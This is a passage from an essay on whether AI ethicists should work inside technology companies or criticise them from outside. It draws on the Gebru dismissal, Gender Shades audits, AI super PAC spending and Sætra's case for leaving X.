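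Neither study is about ethicists. The closest figure comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. According to Gnewuch and Ruas' summary, it found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had an author with financial ties to Big Tech. This shows that ties are common in AI ethics too, but not whether authors with ties wrote milder papers.

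### Critics who lost their jobs and critics who kept them

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is the best-known case of a company apparently silencing an ethicist. Managers told Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, to withdraw her paper on large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. By her account, Google fired her after she objected. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that the company was accepting her resignation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) write that Google fired her for refusing to retract "published work", but the paper wasn't published until March 2021.

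The two sides disagree about how she left, but they agree that Google objected to the paper appearing in that form. This supports the claim that an employer can punish or obstruct criticism. It also counts against the idea that Google benefited from appearing tolerant, because the dispute made the company look intolerant. Thousands of its employees and outside academics signed a protest letter, and the paper became famous.

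Danah boyd and Kate Crawford had a different experience at Microsoft. In 2012, while both worked for its research division, they published *Critical Questions for Big Data*, a widely read critique of research that relies on huge sets of personal data. They also warned that researchers may avoid questions that could cost them access to a social media company's data. So a Big Tech salary doesn't always prevent public criticism. But a company can easily tolerate criticism that mostly concerns others, and boyd and Crawford were criticising a whole way of doing research, much of it on Twitter, when Microsoft did not yet own a large social network.

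Meta's internal research suggests that companies can also silence researchers by withholding their work. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked showed that Meta staff had extensively studied serious harms, such as Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health, but the company had not published the findings. More recently, four Meta staff members told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

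In the latest dispute, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

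The three were safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control, rather than ethicists. Their case is still relevant because an ethicist at OpenAI would have the same employer. They wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, the dismissals could silence colleagues whether or not OpenAI meant them to. But this is one side's view of a dispute. Nobody has published a count of the objections that OpenAI's staff now keep to themselves, and all evidence about silence has this weakness because critics who stay quiet leave no record.

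### What AI companies want from philosophers

In 2026 the press reported that AI companies were hiring philosophers. The numbers are small, with at least six each at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Від безробітних до затребуваних* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times article. The philosopher Luciano Floridi spoke of a "haemorrhaging" from philosophy departments. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) calls this "obviously nonsense", since there are still far more philosophers with doctorates than academic jobs for them.

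H. Mustafa Akyol describes some of the work ethicists do at AI companies in an essay that the magazine The Philosopher (2026) introduced in *Your Sunday Read*. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell leads the team responsible for Claude's "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. Iason Gabriel leads work on AI and morality at Google DeepMind. According to InternetUA, other philosophers at DeepMind work on the ethics of self-driving vehicles or run workshops on moral imagination for engineers.

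Many critics regard this as ethics washing. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, drawing on an article in Wired, reports a fear that philosophical research is becoming part of the companies' marketing. In a passage from Wired that the blog Kottke quotes, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute sees an "elective affinity" between executives who profit from hype and philosophers willing to entertain the idea of an artificial mind. This is another example of industrial selection, since an AI company can hire a philosopher who already thinks its models might be conscious instead of having to persuade one.

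Akyol has a subtler worry, similar to the claim about drift. He thinks a philosopher inside a company may gradually stop asking whether its rules are justified and start helping to apply them more efficiently, even if a university pays her and she is free to publish. He presents this as a risk, not a description of the people he names.

Writing Claude's constitution doesn't seem like a minor task to someone who cares about how the model treats its users, but it would to someone who thinks the real problem is that a few companies control the technology, because a better constitution wouldn't change that. So whether these philosophers have drifted into minor work depends on whether the real problem is structural.

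The virtue economy also describes these jobs less well than it describes a sponsored conference. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* promotes a nine-week summer programme that prepares graduate students "to supply the skills that AI firms are demanding". A company that wanted only a respectable name would have little use for those skills. But it may want both the skills and the name, and a philosopher who does useful work on a model can also appear in the company's advertising.

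### Have insiders changed anything?

The case for working inside these companies depends on results, and there is little good evidence of them. The constitution is the clearest sign that a philosopher can shape a product, but we can't tell how Claude would behave if Anthropic had left the job to its engineers. According to a summary of an Economist article in BenLurkin's forum post *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers* (2026), Gabriel has credited philosophical work with an industry-wide fall in hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. But Gabriel is an insider judging his own field, and engineers were working on the same problem.

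Google's employees won a larger change in 2018, when thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. The episode suggests that staff can change a company's policy by acting together in public, but that the company can later reverse the change. Most of the protesters were not ethicists, and they succeeded more by embarrassing executives than by advising them.

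A case with better measurements comes from Gebru's work before she joined Google. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was least accurate for women with darker skin. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for these women had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%.

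Here a Microsoft employee helped expose a fault in one of the company's products, and Microsoft largely fixed it. But IBM and Megvii, which employed neither author, also cut their error rates substantially. Amazon, which the first test had not covered, still misclassified about 31% of these women. Publicity seems to have mattered more than having an ally on the staff. The fault was also narrow, and a company could correct it without changing how it makes money.

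None of these cases compares an ethicist who joined a company with a similar one who stayed out, so nobody can say how much reform an insider who leaves could have achieved by staying.

### Does anyone trust a company more because it employs ethicists?

The studies of industry ties count grants, jobs and citations but don't measure what people think of the companies, so they don't show whether either route to legitimation works. For example, researchers may cite a Google-funded paper because it interests them, whether or not they trust Google.

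Working with ethicists could even make a company seem less legitimate. Someone who reads that an AI company has hired a philosopher to consider whether its models can suffer might become more worried about the models, and much of the press coverage in 2026 was suspicious of the companies' motives. When Gebru left Google, readers who had never heard of her learned that the company had an ethics team and was in conflict with it.

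An experiment could separate the effect of employing an ethicist from the effect of tolerating their criticism. Researchers would describe the same company to three randomly chosen groups. They would tell the first group nothing about ethicists, the second that the company employs a well-known one, and the third that this ethicist also criticises it in public. They would then ask all three groups how much they trust the company and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. Higher trust in the second group than in the first would show that employing an ethicist legitimises the company, and higher trust in the third than in the second would show that tolerating criticism adds to its legitimacy.

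Whether ethicists weaken demand for regulation matters more than whether they increase trust in a company. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher look to law for a remedy, so an ethicist who makes Google slightly more popular does their cause little harm unless voters or legislators then demand less of the company. Legislators may also react differently from the public, since companies can send their ethicists to speak to them directly.

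## What the authors say ethicists should do

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher recommend that ethicists follow both strategies to some degree, with enough weight on the outside one. They also call stronger political regulation "necessary, if not sufficient" for solving some of the basic problems that AI creates, and don't think companies regulating themselves can replace it. They never say how much weight is enough, and their confidence in combining the strategies varies. In one passage of the 2022 article they say that ethicists must pursue both at once, but in its last sentence they say only that a combination "might be desirable". In the 2023 viewpoint they say that it "is desirable".

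They also leave open whether each ethicist should combine both kinds of work, for example by posting on LinkedIn and advising a parliament, or whether the field should divide them, with some ethicists at Google and others campaigning for laws to restrain it. Dividing the work avoids the problem that few employers would let the same person do both. But it brings back the authors' own worry that insiders make outsiders' work harder. For example, an ethicist at Google who assures a parliamentary committee that the company is reforming itself could undo months of a campaigner's work.

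### Imagining a fight with your funder

In the Communications of the ACM viewpoint, the authors add two practical proposals. The first is that anyone with links to a technology company should imagine challenging it, first internally and then in public, as Gebru did, and ask whether it would respond with resistance, inaction or sanctions.

Suppose a professor has a three-year Google grant that pays two doctoral students and gives her access to YouTube data. She imagines discovering that YouTube's recommendations harm teenagers. If she told her contact at Google, she might get a polite reply and no change. If she published, Google couldn't fire her, but it could cut off the data or decline to renew the grant. Her students would probably lose more than she would. Her university might also be unhappy, especially if it was hoping for a larger donation. She should also check whether the grant agreement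 lets Google review or delay her publications.

The authors say the exercise shows whether an ethicist feels free to speak honestly. But she may feel free because she has never wanted to say anything her funder would mind, and the funder may have chosen her for that reason. So the professor should imagine a criticism that would cost Google a lot of money, such as advising parliament to ban targeted advertising to minors. She should do this before she signs, while she can still ask for a guaranteed right to publish and find other funding for her students.

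An ethicist who passes the test could still be ineffective. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher say that people allied with a company may be unable to change the system fundamentally, even if they can speak freely.

Second, they propose clearer and more transparent boundaries between policy advisers and the companies that governments want to regulate. They cite a New Statesman report on Google's funding of European technology policy institutes, but don't say what the boundaries should be. A parliament could make its advisers disclose their recent grants, which is easy but leaves the ties in place. It could instead remove the ties by excluding anyone with a current grant, but in fields where industry ties are common, that would also exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

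### Can governments do better?

In 2021, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski objected to this turn to government. Critics of Big Tech say that voluntary codes of ethics fail because executives and employees are imperfect people with strong incentives to pursue their own interests. The critics then propose laws, forgetting that this is also true of lawmakers and regulators. Chomanski thinks the critics must either explain why officials would behave better than executives or show that regulation would work even if officials didn't.

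Chomanski draws on public choice theory, which is also where Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher got the idea of a cause-maximising ethicist. Legislators are a small group who can easily bargain with one another, and a lobby can join in by offering campaign money or votes. The public is too large and scattered to do the same. Voters can remove a bad legislator, but most know little about technology policy, and they have to vote on a candidate's whole platform at once. Chomanski also cites research on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that it had increased market concentration, partly because large platforms could bear the costs of complying more easily than smaller rivals.

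He argues that anyone who proposes a change must show that it would avoid the fault they complain of. He would ask the same of someone who wanted less regulation, and he doesn't conclude that governments should leave Big Tech alone.

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher cite Chomanski and grant that political power is dangerous. They reply that technology and unrestrained innovation are also dangerous, that private companies are a central source of those dangers, and that people on the left and the right normally accept government intervention to correct market failures. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer Chomanski, because he asked for a comparison and a list of the harms companies do covers only one side of it.

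A better reply would point to differences between the two kinds of power. Voters can dismiss a government and courts can strike down a regulation, even if these checks work imperfectly, as Chomanski says. Facebook's users can't dismiss Mark Zuckerberg. The reply would also have to defend particular laws, since a rule that small firms can't afford to follow may entrench Google, while a rule that lets users take their contacts to a rival service may weaken it.

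The objection can change what an individual ethicist should do. In the earlier invented example, a 5% chance of a law that solved the whole problem was worth 5 points, and the company job was worth 4. If lobbyists made one in four such laws useless, the outside strategy would be worth only 3.75 points, and she should take the job.

The authors themselves provide some of the evidence for Chomanski's side. They say Big Tech's close ties to political and legal institutions are an even bigger problem than the isolation of outsiders, because they expect the remedy to come from politics. They conclude that ethicists must choose their allies carefully. But if the ties are as close as the authors say, the ties are also a reason to expect worse laws.

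The 2026 US elections are a recent example of such ties. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates, campaigned over AI policy. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that OpenAI's president and investors funded the first, Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the donors to its rival, Public First. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

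AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the closest general election races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to Fortune's tally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

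So the money won fewer close races than its donors presumably hoped. This is mildly encouraging for the outside strategy, although election results are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could hardly change who won but might earn some goodwill from the winner.

The two networks also show how hard it is to find an ally with no industry ties. An ethicist who wants stricter AI laws might support Public First, but she would then be pursuing the outside strategy with help from an AI company's chief executive.

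### Should ethicists be activists?

Since 2022 Sætra has written two more articles about how political an ethicist should be, and he seems to take different positions in them. In the first, he replied to Gijs van Maanen, who had argued that AI ethics is easy to abuse because it produces so many lists of principles that a company can pick whichever restricts it least. Van Maanen wanted ethicists to study particular practices and ask political questions about them, such as who does what to whom and for whose benefit. He suggested that they replace the word "ethical" on their business cards with "politics".

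Sætra replied in *Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023). He agreed that ethics washing is a problem but blamed the companies for it rather than the discipline. Microsoft, for example, has six principles for AI, which it says it developed because the law had not caught up and it needed concrete guidance. The principles are not necessarily bad, but nobody outside Microsoft enforces them. Sætra thinks enforcement has to come from politics.

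Sætra therefore defended a division of labour in which ethicists analyse what a technology does and propose responses, and citizens and their representatives decide which to adopt. Expertise in ethical analysis gives ethicists no political legitimacy, and he did not want a "meritocracy of ethicists". He objected that van Maanen would turn the ethicist into a sort of political activist, who needs her own theory of how to bring about change.

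Two years later, in *To Post or Not to Post*, Sætra proposed a kind of ethics that needs such a theory. He distinguishes three kinds. In descriptive AI ethics, a researcher reports what a platform such as X does to political debate without judging it. Sætra doubts that anyone can do this neutrally, because the researcher may need an account to collect data, and publishing the findings may change how people use the platform. In normative AI ethics, the researcher also says whether the effects are good or bad. In action AI ethics, the researcher accepts an obligation to do something about them.

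The obligation to act comes from Arne Næss's deep ecology, which rests on eight principles. The first seven are claims about the world and its value, such as that human and non-human life has value in itself and that people interfere with nature too much. Under the eighth, anyone who accepts the other seven must help, directly or indirectly, to bring about the necessary changes. Næss joined civil disobedience against hydropower projects in Norway. Sætra drafts four similar principles about X, including that it takes too little responsibility for hateful content and that it is drifting towards right-wing politics.

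To explain why the obligation binds only those who accept it, Sætra uses the philosopher R. B. Brandt's distinction between duties and obligations. Duties usually come with a role, so a university can require its ethicists to do honest research. Obligations, as Sætra uses the word, arise when a person recognises that others have a claim on her. An ethicist is able to act because of her training, and she learns from her research what is wrong, but she has an obligation only if she is also convinced that acting is up to her. A follower of Ayn Rand, who thinks that nobody has to serve other people's interests at their own expense, would not be convinced.

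Under Næss's eighth principle, anyone who agrees with the first seven has the obligation, whether or not they like it. But Sætra says it applies only to people who also accept the obligation itself. An ethicist who agrees that X does serious harm, but thinks her job ends when she has published her findings, would therefore have the obligation if Næss's rule were applied to X, but doesn't have it under Sætra's version.

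Sætra's version is also hard to reconcile with his claim that users of X are complicit in its harms. We don't usually think that people may keep contributing to a harm until they personally accept an obligation to stop. If staying on X is wrong because it contributes to harm, everyone without a good excuse should have a duty to leave. If the contribution is too small to create that duty, as it seems to be for most users, a voluntary obligation makes more sense, but complicity provides less support for it.

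Sætra's two positions can be partly reconciled. In 2023 he was discussing who has the authority to decide, and an ethicist who campaigns against X is only trying to persuade the people who have that authority, as any citizen may. Also, Van Maanen wanted to reform the whole discipline, while action AI ethics is for volunteers. Sætra still insists that action must build on descriptive and normative work, because otherwise it is "pure activism".

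Some of the conflict remains. Sætra presents action as a third form of AI ethics, not as something an ethicist does in her free time, and he wants an organised movement of researchers who actively undermine X. One of his draft principles equates any support for X with support for Donald Trump and his movement. A field that adopted this principle would be taking a side in party politics, which is hard to reconcile with keeping ethics separate from politics. Sætra does not cite his reply to van Maanen in the later article, so readers have to work out for themselves how the two fit together.

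### Leaving X

Sætra tests action AI ethics on his own conduct. He calls himself a hypocrite because he co-wrote the article on the dilemma and then kept using X until mid-2024. By then Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, had dismissed most of the trust and safety staff and said he would fund Trump's campaign. In July 2024 the European Commission said X was breaking EU rules on transparency.

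An ethicist who objects to all this can stay on X and try to change it, or leave and try to weaken it. Sætra compares this to a debate in finance about whether investors worried about the climate should sell their shares in a company or use them to influence it. He left, but he accepts that others may reasonably stay, since nobody knows in advance which will work better. The comparison favours leaving more than he suggests, because a shareholder who stays has a vote and a user of X does not.

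Leaving also does little if everyone else keeps treating X as the place where news breaks. Joe Biden announced his withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race there, and Norwegian newspapers routinely embedded posts from X in their stories even when they had other sources. An ethicist who persuaded one newspaper to stop embedding these posts might achieve more than by closing her own account.

Many academics have at least prepared to leave Twitter. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 scholars on Twitter from January 2023 to December 2024 and found that 18% had opened an account on Bluesky, a rival network. The share was 31% in the arts and humanities and 13% in medicine and health.

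Most scholars who joined Bluesky had not left X by Sætra's standard. As of early 2025, only 18.6% of them had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of the other scholars. Most kept both accounts, and they were more likely to still be active on X than scholars who had never joined Bluesky.

Quelle and colleagues also measured how much scholars influenced each other. People who follow each other tend to be alike and may react to the same news, so the team compared scholars whose contacts had just joined Bluesky with similar scholars whose contacts had not. When a contact joined, a scholar's chance of joining the next day roughly doubled, and the effect faded within a week. The team also found that after a Brazilian court suspended X in August 2024, scholars in other countries became more likely to join Bluesky if they followed Brazilian academics. But if 18% of scholars join over almost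 two years, the average chance of joining is only about 0.03% a day, so doubling it for a few days leads very few more of them to join.

Most scholars didn't wait for many of their contacts to go first. The team attributes about 64% of the moves to a process in which each contact who joins separately raises the chance that a scholar will too, and less than 4% to one that requires several contacts to have joined. They explain that people lose almost nothing by trying Bluesky when they can keep their old account. An ethicist can therefore start moving alone. She would lose more by giving up X, because she would lose any readers who don't follow her, and the study doesn't measure that loss.

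Scholars who found more of their old contacts on their first day on Bluesky stayed longer and posted more. This suggests that having contacts on a new platform helps people stay active there, although keener users may have looked harder for their friends. The finding gives some support to Sætra's proposal that ethicists should organise a joint move and build a community elsewhere. However, Bluesky's users are mostly left of centre, so even a well-organised group might lose the conservative readers it most needs to persuade.

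How much a scholar loses by leaving X also depends on career stage. The scholars in the study were mostly established academics, so its findings may not apply to a doctoral student who needs to be noticed. Sætra acknowledges that he has tenure at a decent university in a safe country. He nonetheless describes people who stay for the sake of their careers as pragmatic and self-interested, which seems too harsh. He also says a consequentialist may count the harm to herself. For a student, that could include harm to her career, while her account adds almost nothing to X's power.

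His practical proposal is fairer. He wants tenured and well-known researchers to lead the actions that technology companies are likely to resent, so that junior colleagues are less exposed. The protection would be incomplete, since a company's recruiters can still see whose student an applicant was. But senior academics could also make leaving easier by refusing to count followers when they sit on hiring committees and by paying their students from public grants.
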